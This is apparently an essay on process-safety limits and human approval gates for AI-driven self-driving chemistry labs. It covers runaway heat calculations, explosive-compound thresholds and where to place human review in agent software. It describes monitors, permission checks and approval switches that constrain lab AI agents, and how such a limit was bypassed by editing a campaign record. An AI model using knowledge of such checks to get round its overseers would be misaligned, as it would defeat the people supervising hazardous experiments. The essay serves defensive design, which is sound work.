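*Q* is the heat that a litre of mixture can release, and *c* is the heat needed to warm a litre by one kelvin. Suppose the toluene reaction releases 150 kJ per mole and *c* is 1.5 kJ per litre per kelvin. This value of *c* is realistic, since a safety lecture at Masaryk University (2020) gives about 1.8 kJ per kilogram per kelvin for organic solvents, and a litre of toluene weighs about 0.87 kg. At 0.45 M, the temperature rise is 0.45 × 150 / 1.5 = 45 K. A mixture starting at 75 °C could therefore reach 120 °C, above toluene's boiling point of 111 °C.

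Engineers call this end point the maximum temperature of the synthesis reaction, or MTSR. For this reaction, it equals the starting temperature in °C plus 100 times the concentration in M. The validated run at 80 °C and 0.1 M could have reached 90 °C, and the one at 25 °C and 0.5 M could have reached 75 °C. None of the platform's six past runs could have exceeded 90 °C, but the new proposal could get 30 K hotter than that.

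The formula also helps a chemist amend a proposal. The reaction the optimiser requested earlier, at 92 °C and 0.4 M, could reach 132 °C. Lowering the starting temperature to 85 °C would still allow it to reach 125 °C. Halving the volume would not change the MTSR, because it halves both the heat released and the amount of liquid to warm. Diluting the mixture to 0.19 M at 92 °C would bring the MTSR down to the boiling point.

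The calculation so far assumes that all the reagents are in the vial from the start. If a robot adds one of them gradually, only the unreacted part can release heat after a failure. The MTSR is then the process temperature plus *X* × Δ*T*, where *X* is the largest unreacted fraction. Stoessel's lecture *Thermal Process Safety* (2020) works through a 2,500 kg batch in acetone at 40 °C. The full temperature rise is 135 K, but slow addition keeps the unreacted fraction to 30%, so the MTSR is 81 °C instead of 175 °C. The same fraction would give the toluene proposal an MTSR of 88.5 °C.

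This lower figure holds only while the pump and stirrer work as planned. A lab that relies on slow addition to put a proposal in a lower tier should also have an interlock that stops the feed if the stirrer fails or the vessel gets too hot or too cold.

### Decomposition and the time available

At 120 °C, the mixture might also start to decompose and release more heat. How dangerous this is depends on how much energy the decomposition releases and how soon it becomes violent. Engineers estimate the delay with the time to maximum rate, which again assumes that no heat escapes:

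TMR = *c*ₚ*RT*² / (*qE*)

Here *c*ₚ is the heat capacity per kilogram, *R* is the gas constant, *T* is the absolute temperature, *q* is the rate of heat release per kilogram at that temperature, and *E* is the activation energy, which determines how steeply the rate rises with temperature.

Stoessel gives an example of what plant managers used to see in safety reports, a decomposition with a total energy of 500 J/g and a heat release rate of 10 W/kg at 150 °C. Few managers could tell from this whether 150 °C was safe. With a heat capacity of 2 kJ per kilogram per kelvin and an assumed activation energy of 100 kJ/mol, the formula gives about 50 minutes for the decomposition to reach its maximum rate. The mixture could therefore heat itself by 250 K and explode within an hour. Starting at about 102 °C, it would take 24 hours to reach the maximum rate. Engineers call this temperature TD24 and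 often use it as the upper limit for thermal stability.

The decomposition temperature on a supplier's data sheet is a poor substitute for TD24. In 2020, a dryer exploded at Optima Belle, a contract manufacturer, while removing water from a chlorine-containing compound for a customer. The customer's documents listed decomposition at 240 to 250 °C, so the planned 100 to 130 °C seemed to leave a wide margin. After the explosion, the CSB reported that differential scanning calorimetry (DSC) detected decomposition from 114 °C. Accelerating rate calorimetry, which follows a sample as it heats itself in an insulated cell, detected it from 82 °C. TD24 was only 49 °C, at least 50 K below the planned temperature range.

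A lab without a measured TD24 can use a large safety margin instead. Tickner, Gillespie and Hoyle (2015), in *Screening Protocol to Identify Potentially Explosive Compounds in Early Stage Development*, describe how the drug company AstraZeneca screens new compounds. They warn that decomposition can begin 100 K lower at large scale than in a DSC test. Subtracting 100 K from the DSC result would have given 14 °C for the Optima Belle compound, a more cautious limit than the measured TD24. By this rule, the toluene mixture would need a DSC onset above 220 °C before a chemist could dismiss decomposition at 120 °C. A reviewer can reasonably request a DSC test, since it uses 1 to 3 milligrams of sample and typically takes a few hours.

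### Stoessel's criticality classes

Stoessel rates a runaway's severity by its temperature rise and its probability by the time available to stop it. A rise below 50 K is low severity if no pressure builds up, 50 to 200 K is medium, and more than 200 K is high. A time to maximum rate of at least 24 hours means a low probability, 8 to 24 hours medium, and 8 hours or less high.

The toluene proposal's temperature rise of 45 K seems to be low severity, but the sealed vial fails the pressure condition. The 45 K also leaves out any heat from decomposition. In the acetone example, decomposition adds 89 K to the main reaction's 135 K, which moves the total from medium to high severity.

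Stoessel compares the MTSR and TD24 with the maximum temperature for technical reasons (MTT) to decide what protection a process needs. In an open vessel the MTT is the boiling point, and in a closed one it is the temperature at which the pressure reaches the vessel's safe limit. The order of the three temperatures determines the criticality class.

| Class | Order, from lowest to highest | Response |
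|---|---|---|
| 1 | MTSR, MTT, TD24 | No special measures |
| 2 | MTSR, TD24, MTT | No special measures, but avoid conditions that trap heat |
| 3 | MTT, MTSR, TD24 | Technical measures; boiling or pressure relief can act as a barrier |
| 4 | MTT, TD24, MTSR | As for class 3, but decomposition may start if the barrier fails |
| 5 | TD24 below both MTSR and MTT | Redesign the process or provide emergency measures |

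If the toluene proposal's MTT is the boiling point, its class depends on TD24, which nobody has measured. The proposal is in class 3 if TD24 is above 120 °C, class 4 if it is between 111 and 120 °C, and class 5 if it is below 111 °C. A chemist cannot determine the class from the recipe alone, so the proposal should go to a specialist with test data.

Small differences between these temperatures can matter a great deal. *Review on hazard classification methodology*, a student report by Prach and Zhao at Purdue University, applies the classes to the 2007 explosion at T2 Laboratories in Florida. The reactor's cooling failed at 182 °C. The report gives an MTSR of 199 °C, about 6 K above TD24, which puts the reaction in class 5. The reactor exploded about ten minutes after the cooling failed, killing four people and injuring 28.

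Boiling can help in a plant because it carries heat away. Stoessel's acetone mixture would produce vapour at a rate equivalent to 200 kW, and the plant's condenser can remove 250 kW. A sealed vial has no condenser, so the vapour raises the pressure instead. At 120 °C, toluene vapour and trapped air would together raise the pressure to about 1.6 bar above atmospheric, even if the reaction made no gas.

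Whether that is dangerous depends on how much pressure the vial and its cap can withstand. *Criticality Classes for Physical Unit Operations* (Stoessel, Nanchen and Tran-Van, 2025) gives an MTT of 88 °C for a toluene solution in drums that can withstand 0.5 bar. If the platform's vials were no stronger, even the validated run at 80 °C and 0.1 M could have exceeded their limit. If they could hold 10 bar, the MTT would be far above 120 °C, and the proposal would fall into class 1 or 2 as long as TD24 was also above 120 °C. The manufacturer's pressure rating for the vial therefore belongs in the lab's records, along with the heat of reaction. Prach and Zhao point out that reactions that produce gas need particular care, because the pressure may reach its limit before the liquid boils.

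Stoessel and colleagues also apply the classes to drying, storage and other steps where no reaction is intended. In these steps the danger is a faulty heater, so they replace the MTSR with the highest temperature the heater can produce. In one example, a dryer keeps its product at 50 °C but is heated by steam at 160 °C. The steam puts the dryer in class 5, and switching to hot water lowers it to class 2. Similarly, a laboratory hotplate that can reach 300 °C is a hazard even if the software sets it to 50 °C, unless a separate cut-out limits its temperature.

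One suggested stability limit for long steps is a time to maximum rate of four times the step's duration. A vial that stays warm on a robot's rack from Friday evening to Monday morning, about 64 hours, would need a time to maximum rate of more than ten days, so TD24, the temperature at which that time is 24 hours, is not a strict enough limit for it.

### Heat loss from small vials

The adiabatic calculation exaggerates the danger of many small experiments because real vials lose heat. One millilitre of the proposed toluene mixture can release 67.5 joules. If the vial loses 0.01 watts for each degree above its surroundings, which is plausible in still air, and the reaction releases its heat evenly over an hour, the mixture warms by only about 2 K. A litre in a vessel of the same shape would warm by about 17 K, because it has 1,000 times as much heat to lose but only 100 times the surface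 area.

But if the reaction releases all its heat in ten seconds, very little escapes from the vial, and the mixture warms by nearly 44 K, almost the full adiabatic rise. Warming a two-gram glass vial takes about as much heat as warming the millilitre of solution inside it, so the glass could halve the rise, but only if the reaction is slow enough for the glass to warm with the solution. Small vials therefore protect well against slow reactions and much less against fast ones.

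A platform also usually runs several vials at once. In a heated block with 96 vials, those in the middle cool more slowly than a vial standing alone because their neighbours are warm and may be releasing heat at the same time. A lab can check this by putting a temperature probe in a central vial during a validated run.

These corrections should affect which tier a proposal falls into, but the lab should keep the adiabatic figure in its records. If a successful reaction is later run in a flask, most of the protection that heat loss provided disappears. The 120 °C estimate still applies because it doesn't depend on vessel size.

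### Explosive compounds and amounts

AstraZeneca relies on containment for much of its laboratory work, keeping reactions small enough for a fume cupboard to contain any sudden heat or gas. Tickner and colleagues say this works only if nobody uses, makes or isolates an explosive. They cite estimates that one gram of explosive can seriously injure someone holding it, ten grams can very seriously injure someone nearby, and 100 grams would almost certainly kill someone very close to it.

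AstraZeneca's chemists first check each substance for groups of atoms associated with explosions. If they find one, they ask the process-safety department for advice. The next step is usually a differential scanning calorimetry (DSC) test to measure the decomposition energy. United Nations transport rules exempt organic substances below 500 J/g from the main explosives tests. AstraZeneca uses 800 J/g for screening, because industry generally considers the UN criteria too cautious for ordinary processing. It treats azides separately and recommends limited quantities until chemists have tested them further.

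A compound at or above 800 J/g gets a more demanding test. Chemists heat about three grams in a sealed glass tube and measure how fast the pressure rises. If the pressure goes from 200 to 400 pounds per square inch in 100 milliseconds or less, they treat the compound as potentially explosive. Dry 2,4-dinitrophenylhydrazine took 4 milliseconds, but with 30% water it took 53 seconds. A robot that evaporates the solvent from a product can therefore turn a fairly safe mixture into an explosive one, so the allow-list should treat drying as a separate operation.

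The tube test is also sometimes wrong. One nitropyrazole compound passed with a time of 140 seconds, although it gave a positive result in a UN test that heats a confined sample. Tickner and colleagues explain that this compound first decomposes gently and gives off gas, which hides the more violent stage that follows. A specialist therefore needs to see the whole pressure curve as well as the pass or fail result.

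AstraZeneca also sets limits by amount. For lower-risk compounds, such as those with one nitro group and at least eight carbon atoms, chemists consult the process-safety group for amounts above 10 grams. For more than 100 milligrams of a higher-risk compound, such as a perchlorate or diazonium salt, chemists should avoid isolating the compound and should keep it in at least five times its weight of solvent, unless test results and specialist advice support doing otherwise.

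The University of Illinois has a simpler "Rule of Six", under which a molecule should have at least six carbon atoms, or other atoms of similar size, for every energetic group. The university also advises researchers to run potentially explosive chemistry with less than one gram at first, and never to scale a reaction up more than fivefold at a time. The Texas Tech students' final batch was more than thirty times as large as their earlier ones. The TEMPO chemists' 500-fold increase would have taken four steps under the fivefold limit, though they were not working with compounds of this kind.

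A platform has to count the material in each container as well as in each experiment. If the toluene reaction's product weighs 200 grams per mole, a one-millilitre vial at 0.45 M contains about 90 milligrams, which is below AstraZeneca's 100-milligram threshold. But 100 such vials a day would put 9 grams into the waste bottle, and no single proposal would include that total.

### Tiers for the toluene platform

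The table shows how the invented lab might turn these published figures into rules. A proposal goes to the highest tier that any of its properties requires.

| Tier | Who decides | Proposals it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Run automatically | The software, within limits a chemist has approved | Inside the validated envelope, with an MTSR of 90 °C or less and no explosive groups |
| Chemist approves | A chemist who knows the reaction | Outside the envelope, but with an MTSR below both 111 °C and TD24, and a rise below 50 K |
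| Specialist approves | A process-safety specialist with test data | MTSR above 111 °C, a rise of 50 K or more, an explosive group, or no decomposition data |
| Refuse | Nobody at the gate can override it | Set temperature above 100 °C, criticality class 5, or more than 100 milligrams of an isolated higher-risk compound |

The proposal for 75 °C and 0.45 M goes to the specialist because of its MTSR. If tests show that TD24 is 150 °C and the vials can hold 5 bar, the specialist can reasonably approve it. The optimiser or the chemist could also reduce the concentration to 0.3 M, which would lower the MTSR to 105 °C. The chemist could then approve the experiment without the specialist, provided decomposition data are available.

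A single set of tests on the reaction mixture can provide decomposition data for a whole campaign, as long as the reagents, solvent and products stay the same. This limits the work that the last condition in the specialist's tier creates for a new platform, which starts with no such data. Once the tests are done, the specialist can approve a range of conditions in advance, and the chemist handles individual proposals within that range.

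Both approvers need the authority to refuse. A graduate student whose thesis depends on the platform's results, or who works for the person who wants the experiment, will find it hard to refuse, however good their chemistry is. A small lab without a process-safety specialist would need to arrange access to one through the university's safety office or an outside testing company before it opens the third tier. Until then, the software should reject third-tier proposals.

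### When a review is worth its cost

The thermal cut-offs determine which proposals could be dangerous, but not how many reviews are worth paying for. A simple calculation can help with this. Let *p* be the chance that a proposal causes harm if it runs, *L* the loss if it does, *d* the chance that a reviewer catches a harmful proposal, and *c* the cost of the review.

Without a review, the expected loss is *pL*. With one, the lab pays *c* and still expects to lose *p*(1 − *d*)*L* from the harmful proposals that the reviewer misses. The review is worth paying for if

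*c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L* < *pL*, which simplifies to *p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose a review costs $50, the reviewer catches 80% of harmful proposals, and an accident would do $100,000 of damage to the platform. A review is then worth its cost only when the chance of harm is above 50 / (0.8 × 100,000), or 1 in 1,600. These figures are invented, and the threshold changes in proportion to them. If the worst outcome is a ruined set of vials worth $500, the threshold rises to 1 in 8.

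*p* is the hardest number to estimate. After *n* similar runs with no accident, a lab can be 95% confident only that *p* is below roughly 3/*n*. Showing that *p* is below 1 in 1,600 would take about 4,800 uneventful runs under comparable conditions, or 48 days of the toluene platform's entire output. After six uneventful runs, a lab cannot rule out a chance of one in three. At these costs, a lab with little experience of a reaction can't use its safe record to justify skipping reviews. It needs other evidence that the risk is low, such as a heat calculation showing that the mixture cannot get hot enough to cause damage.

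The same reasoning applies to the choice between a chemist and a specialist. Suppose the specialist's review, including tests, costs $1,000 and catches 95% of harmful proposals. The lab pays an extra $950 to catch another 15% of them, which is worthwhile when *p* is above 950 / (0.15 × 100,000), or about 1 in 16. If the possible loss is $1 million instead of $100,000, the threshold falls to about 1 in 160. Specialists should therefore review only the few proposals where the chance of harm or the possible loss is high.

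When reviewers are poor, the formula results in fewer proposals being sent for review. If *d* falls to 0.4, for example, the threshold rises to 1 in 800. This is because each review now prevents less harm, but the experiments are no safer, so the lab should narrow the conditions that run automatically or improve the reviews. Detection can also fall as the number of reviews grows, so *d* is not a constant.

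The calculation also leaves out the value lost when a reviewer refuses a good experiment. A lab can include this by adding the expected loss to *c*, which raises the threshold.

### Why serious injury needs a hard limit

This rule works reasonably well for broken equipment, since the lab pays for both the reviews and the repairs, but badly for serious injuries. If the lab values an injury at $10 million, the threshold becomes 1 in 160,000. It would then take about 480,000 uneventful runs, or 13 years at 100 runs a day, to show that a type of experiment was below the threshold.

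A review also leaves too much risk. If a proposal has a 1 in 100 chance of injuring someone, a reviewer who catches 80% of harmful proposals reduces the chance to 1 in 500. A platform could run 500 such experiments in a week, which would mean about one expected injury a week. The person hurt may be a cleaner or a student at the next bench, who had no part in deciding that another review wasn't worthwhile.

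Process engineers are similarly cautious about relying on people. In an example from Stoessel, a reactor loses its cooling water. An interlock that stops the feed reduces the estimated frequency of an accident tenfold, and a pressure-relief valve reduces it a hundredfold. Stoessel counts no reduction for emergency cooling that an operator has to start after an alarm. A reviewer at an approval gate has more time to think than that operator, but the example is still a good reason not to make the reviewer the only protection against injury.

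A hard limit should exclude any experiment that could seriously injure someone if the reviewer made a mistake. It might cap the amount of any isolated compound with an explosive functional group, or require a closed blast-resistant enclosure for certain reactions. The reviewer then decides only on experiments whose worst likely outcome is damage the lab can tolerate.

### Rules from the Hein Lab

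In *RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs*, Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues describe how a working self-driving lab developed its safety rules. RABIT is software that checks each command before it reaches the equipment in the Hein Lab, a chemistry lab at the University of British Columbia. The team drew its rules from three months of recorded commands, the checks already in the lab's scripts, and conversations with its researchers. When a rule inferred from the records conflicted with the researchers' safety criteria, the team followed the researchers.

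This produced eleven general rules and four specific to the lab. For example, a robot arm can't enter a device with a closed door, and a centrifuge can accept a container only if it has a stopper. One rule from the Hein Lab allows liquid into a container only if it already holds a solid. That may be sensible for the lab's solubility experiments, but other chemistry often needs the opposite order. Recorded commands show what a lab usually does, but someone who knows the work must judge which habits matter for safety.

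Only one of the fifteen rules covers temperature. It requires settings such as temperature and stirring speed to stay below a threshold set for each device. No rule covers how much heat a reaction could release, so RABIT would allow the toluene proposal if the hotplate's limit were 100 °C. RABIT also has no approval tiers. When a command breaks a rule, the software stops the experiment and alerts the user.

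To test RABIT, a colleague acted as an inexperienced programmer and introduced 16 potentially unsafe changes into the lab's scripts. RABIT caught eight at first, 12 after the team improved it, and 13 with a simulator. The 12 included all six changes that could have broken expensive equipment. RABIT raised no false alarms during the tests, but Wattoo and colleagues warn that the detection rate may not reflect everyday use.

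Entering the thresholds introduced mistakes. One researcher spent about three hours describing the lab's equipment to RABIT, and the team then spent about four hours correcting the entries, including a minus sign that should have been a plus. A wrong sign or decimal point in a thermal limit could put every later proposal in the wrong tier, so a second person should check the limits before the platform uses them.

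### Universities and companies

University labs usually leave approval to the supervisor. Many U.S. universities meet OSHA's prior-approval requirement with a form that lists hazardous chemicals or operations and requires the supervisor's signature. The supervisor often knows the chemistry better than anyone else available, but also has an interest in getting the result. The University of Illinois asks researchers to complete a written risk assessment and discuss it with experienced colleagues before they start a new procedure. Its guidance on explosive compounds sets clear limits on scale but doesn't name an approver.

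Companies more often separate the person who wants the experiment from the person who judges its hazards. At AstraZeneca, the process-safety department advises and runs tests, and it becomes more involved as the amount of material and the risk increase. Some companies also hold reactive-chemicals reviews, in which chemists, engineers and safety specialists examine the test data before a process moves to larger equipment.

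Plants then use management of change to stop an approved process from drifting. In the United States, OSHA's process-safety standard requires written procedures for changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and operating methods, except for a "replacement in kind". The standard applies to processes with large quantities of hazardous chemicals, so most research labs fall outside it, but the same approach works well for a self-driving lab. Replacing a broken vial with an identical one needs no approval, but if the new vial has a lower pressure rating, the next proposal should go back to the gate.

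Industrial procedures can also fail, as they did at Optima Belle. Neither the manufacturer nor its customer had a formal policy for assessing thermal hazards. One of the customer's employees assembled the technical documents for the job but left out a 1989 report with relevant test data, probably without knowing it existed. Optima Belle's staff searched public databases and found little. After the explosion, the CSB searched the web and found an estimate that the compound could begin to decompose uncontrollably at temperatures as low as 45 °C.

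A cloud lab, which runs experiments that customers submit remotely, faces much the same problem because it has to judge a sample largely from what the customer says about it. A lab that requires only a safety data sheet at intake might have accepted the Optima Belle compound based on a sheet listing a decomposition temperature of 240 °C. A competing supplier warned in its sheet for the same substance that self-sustaining decomposition could occur above 80 °C. For anything it plans to heat, the lab should ask for measured decomposition data and the test method, and send the sample to a specialist if the customer has none.

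Self-driving labs have published much less about their limits than AstraZeneca has. The Toronto group reports limits on instrument use, the Hein Lab reports rules for equipment, and the TEMPO team reports that chemists reviewed its plans. None of them gives a temperature rise, decomposition energy or time to maximum rate at which a proposal must go to a person. In the RABIT paper, Wattoo and colleagues include one script that limits a solid dose to 10 milligrams, but they do not link this number to a chemical hazard.

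In their review *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery*, Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026) report that most platforms have no structured way to decide when to defer to an expert, including when they encounter untested conditions. Hazard detection usually consists of simple temperature or pressure alarms, which respond only after an experiment has started. Scheduling software may also ignore safety constraints and could plan a heat-releasing reaction in an unventilated, enclosed space.

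Liu and colleagues suggest adding a chemical-safety agent, a separate AI system that would assess the hazards before a person approves a campaign's limits. This is a sensible time to calculate the MTSR across the whole range of conditions, because the lab can still order tests or change the range while no experiment is waiting. For the toluene platform, the calculation would have shown that limits of 80 °C and 0.5 M, each reasonable on its own, together allow a mixture to reach 130 °C.

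## Placing the pause in the lab's software

A chemist who approves limits of 80 °C and 0.5 M for a campaign makes one decision that covers every experiment the optimiser later chooses within them. The chemist could instead approve each batch of vials, each vial, or each command to the robot. Moving the pause for approval changes how many decisions the chemist makes, how much of the experiment they see each time, and how much can go wrong before the next review.

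### From single commands to whole campaigns

The toluene platform makes 100 proposals a day. Suppose each takes eight commands, such as dosing, sealing and heating, the robot runs vials in batches of 24, and a campaign lasts two weeks, which gives one chemist 80 working hours. If everything needed approval, the four options would compare as follows.

| Approval of each | Decisions in two weeks | Time available for each | What the chemist sees | What can run before the next review |
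|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 11,200 | 26 seconds | One action and its settings | One action |
| Experiment | 1,400 | 3.4 minutes | The full recipe for one vial | One vial, with about 68 joules of reaction heat at 0.45 M |
| Batch | About 58 | 82 minutes | 24 recipes and their places in the heating block | 24 vials, with about 1.6 kilojoules |
| Campaign | 1 | 80 hours | The limits, but no experiments | 1,400 vials, and up to 126 grams of product in the waste |

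Requiring a chemist to approve every command lets the robot do the least between reviews, but it makes the chemistry hard to judge. "Dose to 0.45 M" and "heat to 75 °C" are both ordinary commands. The hazard comes from combining them, which the chemist would have to notice across two separate requests. Refusing a command halfway through also leaves a mixed vial on the robot. If the robot has already added peroxide to a copper catalyst, the mixture reacts while it waits. The software should therefore pause for approval before the robot mixes the reagents.

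Approving whole experiments avoids both problems. Approving them in batches also lets reviewers judge whether 24 warm vials in one block will heat each other, which they can't tell from a single recipe.

The bigger change is from approving a batch to approving a campaign. In a campaign, the chemist approves a region of conditions from which the software later picks experiments, rather than specific experiments that already exist, so the approval is only as good as the limits of that region. Approving limits of 80 °C and 0.5 M also means accepting the 130 °C worst case, even if the chemist didn't calculate it before signing.

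A gate with a trigger combines the two. The chemist approves a region once and then sees only the proposals that fall outside it. If 5% of proposals do, the chemist makes one large decision and 70 small ones over the two-week campaign.

### Safe-SDL's levels and layers

*Safe-SDL* defines six levels of autonomy. At Level 0 the AI only advises. At Level 1 a person approves each step, and at Level 2 the AI acts while a person watches continuously. Level 3 lets the system run by itself within strictly defined limits, with a person on standby. Level 4 allows longer runs with periodic oversight, and Level 5 is full independence, which is theoretical.

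Approval of commands, experiments or batches is closest to Level 1, since a person has approved everything that runs. Campaign approval is Level 3 if somebody is on standby and closer to Level 4 otherwise. A gate with a trigger doesn't fit a single level, because familiar proposals run at Level 3 and unfamiliar ones at Level 1. *Safe-SDL* allows for this, since at its intermediate levels the system hands over to a person when it nears the edge of its permitted domain or encounters something new.

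The framework also divides the lab's software into three layers. In the top layer, an AI model plans experiments. The middle layer turns the plans into commands and contains a "safety kernel", a trusted program that makes the final decision on whether anything runs. The bottom layer controls the hardware in real time. *Safe-SDL* mentions human review of novel or high-risk designs in the planning layer, but approved plans are turned into commands afterwards, so the chemist's review would not catch an error made in that step.

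The middle layer is a better place for the pause. The software there handles every request in a fixed order: it records the request, locks the equipment and notes its current state, simulates the operation, tests the simulated result against the limits, runs the experiment, and confirms that the outcome matches the plan. If the pause comes right after the limit test, the chemist can see the predicted temperature and doesn't have to review proposals that a hard limit would reject.

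If the software kept the equipment locked while a proposal waited for approval from 17:00 on Friday to 9:00 on Monday, it would tie up a heater for 64 hours, and the recorded state of the equipment would be out of date by Monday. The software should release the lock during the wait, then lock the equipment again and repeat the simulation and test once the chemist has approved.

In the bottom layer, *Safe-SDL* uses control barrier functions, which correct commands as they run. The method starts with a safety margin *h* that is positive while the system is safe. For the toluene platform it could be *h* = 100 − *T*, the distance in degrees from the hard limit. The controller then requires that the margin never shrinks faster than a set fraction of itself:

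d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*γh*, which here means d*T*/d*t* ≤ *γ*(100 − *T*)

With *γ* at 0.1 per minute, a vial at 92 °C may warm by at most 0.8 °C a minute. If the planner sets a rate of 5 °C a minute, the controller substitutes 0.8, the nearest value that meets the rule. It makes this change without human approval, so the log has to record both what the chemist approved and what ran.

The method also depends on having enough cooling. If a reaction heats the vial by 3 °C a minute and full cooling can lower its temperature by only 2 °C a minute, the temperature climbs by 1 °C a minute. No available command then satisfies the rule, and it is too late to refuse the experiment.

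### The case for approving each action

Large research facilities have good reasons to ask a person to approve individual actions. In *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) draw on experience with AI agents at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility near Chicago. They advise treating an agent as a fallible operator and having a person confirm any instrument action that is consequential or cannot be undone, as well as any operation that changes data on the host computers.

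Requiring approval for each action need not mean thousands of confirmations. Du and colleagues also recommend giving agents high-level tools, such as one command that acquires an image, in place of separate commands for the motors, the shutter and the detector. A person asked to confirm the larger command can judge what they are approving. The equivalent in chemistry would be a single command to run a reaction at 75 °C and 0.45 M, so approving the action would also mean approving the experiment.

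Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc (2025) take a similar approach in *Osprey*, a software framework for AI agents in control systems. The agent writes out its entire plan before it uses any tool. An operator can then approve, edit or reject individual steps, and the software saves its state during the wait so that it can resume later. The group installed Osprey at the Advanced Light Source, a particle accelerator in Berkeley that supplies X-rays to more than 40 experimental stations, where every step that controls the machine needs human approval. This is reasonable for equipment that so many groups share, especially when requests come from an operator who is already at the controls.

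Even so, a single "step" can include many actions. In the group's demonstration, an operator asked for a script that would vary the gap in the magnet arrays that produce the X-rays through 30 settings in each direction and measure the beam at each one. Approving that script means approving about 60 movements for each array.

*Safe-SDL* presents Osprey's plan approval as a requirement, but Hellert and colleagues describe it as optional. An operator can turn it on, or change which actions need approval, by typing a short command during a session. That flexibility is useful for harmless work such as reading old data. On a chemistry platform, an operator impatient for a result should not be able to switch approval off, so the software should require an authorised approver for any change to these settings and record the change.

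### AutoDNA and the case for freedom

Some experiments involve too many operations for anyone to approve them one by one. AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which AI agents plan and run molecular biology experiments, stored a digital message in DNA and read it back. The full cycle took 11,382 hardware operations, according to the Chinese news report *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世* (江, 2026). Approving them all at ten seconds each would take about 32 hours.

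Giving agents the freedom to choose experimental conditions can also improve the science. *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier preprint on the system, describes agents that set out to improve enzymatic DNA synthesis. They compared two washing buffers, added a surfactant called Tween-20, and raised the concentrations of the enzyme, its cobalt cofactor and the DNA building blocks. The yield of each synthesis step rose from 93% to 98%. The agents then tried to shorten the reaction, but stopped when the yield slipped. Wu and colleagues present it as an advantage that the agents built the range of options themselves instead of working from one that people had defined in advance.

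The synthetic biologist Julius Lucks objected to this arrangement after *Nature* published the AutoDNA paper in November 2026. "You set up this operation, and then you're not in the loop," he told the journal's news team (quoted in Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*). Haibo Chen, one of the system's developers, replied that the lab would need a dedicated biosafety and biosecurity plan, with explicit steps for human authorisation and a way to monitor and pause experiments in progress.

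Chen largely conceded the point. Turner notes that people prepared reagents, restocked supplies, dealt with a few equipment failures and interpreted some results, so they were more involved than the preprint's phrase "without human intervention" suggests. But restocking supplies doesn't give anyone a chance to refuse an experiment.

AutoDNA checks its own work before running it. In one test reported in the preprint, an agent detected that its program had left out a reagent transfer, an error that would have left the instruments processing empty wells. In a commentary on the paper, James Zou distinguished this kind of operational safety from biosecurity and called for labs to screen proposed experiments before they run. The same distinction applies to chemical hazards, since a simulation can confirm that a vial is in the heater without establishing whether its contents are safe to heat.

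Lucks's objection is strongest when the agents work without approved limits. If they decide which reagents and concentrations to consider, a person can't approve the range of conditions in advance and doesn't see individual experiments either. An approval gate for new reagents would have paused the work when the agents introduced Tween-20. A reviewer could have approved it almost immediately, since it is a mild detergent that many biology labs stock, and would then have known that the agents had changed the recipe.

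### One approval for a whole campaign

The University of Toronto study of November 2026 is a detailed test of giving an AI agent freedom within approved limits. Liu and colleagues gave the agent access to a liquid chromatography–mass spectrometry instrument, which separates a mixture and identifies its components by mass. Chemists had prepared a 28-well plate by hand, with six oxidant systems at four strengths each, plus four controls. The aim was to find which conditions produced the most of a particular dye. The agent chose which wells to measure and in what order, interpreted the results, and decided which measurements to repeat.

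Before the campaign could start, the researcher saw a card in the project's chat window with buttons to approve or deny the campaign. The card listed the objective, the measure of success, the instrument method, the injection volume, the maximum number of injections and the wells that the agent could use. The researcher approved the campaign once. A separate switch let the agent act, and the researcher could turn it off at any time. An emergency stop overrode both the approval and the switch.

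After that, every request for an injection went through a series of checks. Software running alongside the agent compared the request with the approved limits, the instrument method, the switch and the emergency stop. The laboratory's database service confirmed that the sample existed and belonged to the project. A program on the instrument's own computer reserved the instrument, then checked its state, its queue and the list of approved methods. Finally, the software looked for signs that the run had failed to start. The agent received an explanation whenever a check failed.

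The checks refused or deferred 12 requests while the agent made 465 tool calls. Six were duplicates: three identical calls in a row and three requests for wells already in the queue. Two would have created a second set of limits for the same experiment, two clashed with another session on the instrument, and one arrived when the queue was full. The remaining request came before the researcher had switched the agent on, and the agent responded by posting it in the chat for the researcher to consider. All 12 came in the first 52 minutes.

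The refusal rate was 2.6% (12 of 465 calls), but this is a poor measure of how risky the agent's requests were, because many calls only read or analysed data and just 31 led to injections. The agent also never requested an unapproved method or exceeded its injection limit, so the campaign did not show those two checks stopping anything.

The longest stretch without a message from the researcher lasted 8 hours and 27 minutes, during which the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results. Being able to run this long without a reply is the main benefit of campaign approval, because a design that required approval for each injection would have needed 13 replies in that time. The campaign gave usable data for 26 of the 28 wells and identified potassium permanganate as the best oxidant, which a separate analysis of the same measurements confirmed.

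Soon after the approval, the researcher decided to have every well measured, and the limit was raised from 20 injections to 30 directly in the campaign record. From then on, the software enforced a limit that had never been through the approval step. The agent finished after exactly 20 injections, so the original limit would have been enough.

This did no harm, but a limit can affect an agent's choices long before the agent reaches it. Liu and colleagues later reran the campaign on stored data with different injection limits. When the limit was tight, the agent typically found the best well at about its seventh injection. In the one rerun that allowed 28, it worked through the plate in order and reached the best well at its 21st. One run is weak evidence, but it suggests that raising a limit can change the whole course of a campaign.

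The study has two other limits besides the lack of chemical checks and of a tested pause for review. Nobody used the emergency stop, which lets an injection already under way finish. The reactions were also over before the agent began, so a poor choice would mostly have wasted instrument time. Liu and colleagues have shown that one approval can cover a night of measurements, but they did not test whether it can safely cover heating reactive mixtures overnight. The group names sample preparation as its next step.

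### Checking the plan as a whole

Before anyone can approve a campaign, the software must have an exact specification of what it will run. *Talk Freely, Execute Strictly* (Strickland, Vijeta and colleagues, 2026) proposes schema-gated orchestration to ensure this. A schema is a machine-readable description of what a valid request must contain. A researcher can discuss ideas freely with an AI model, but the model has no authority over execution. A workflow runs only after all of it, including the dependencies between its steps, passes a check against the schema.

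Checking the workflow as a whole solves the problem of the two innocent commands. A schema for the toluene platform could allow temperatures from 25 to 80 °C and concentrations from 0.1 to 0.5 M, and add a rule linking them:

temperature in °C + 100 × concentration in M ≤ 90

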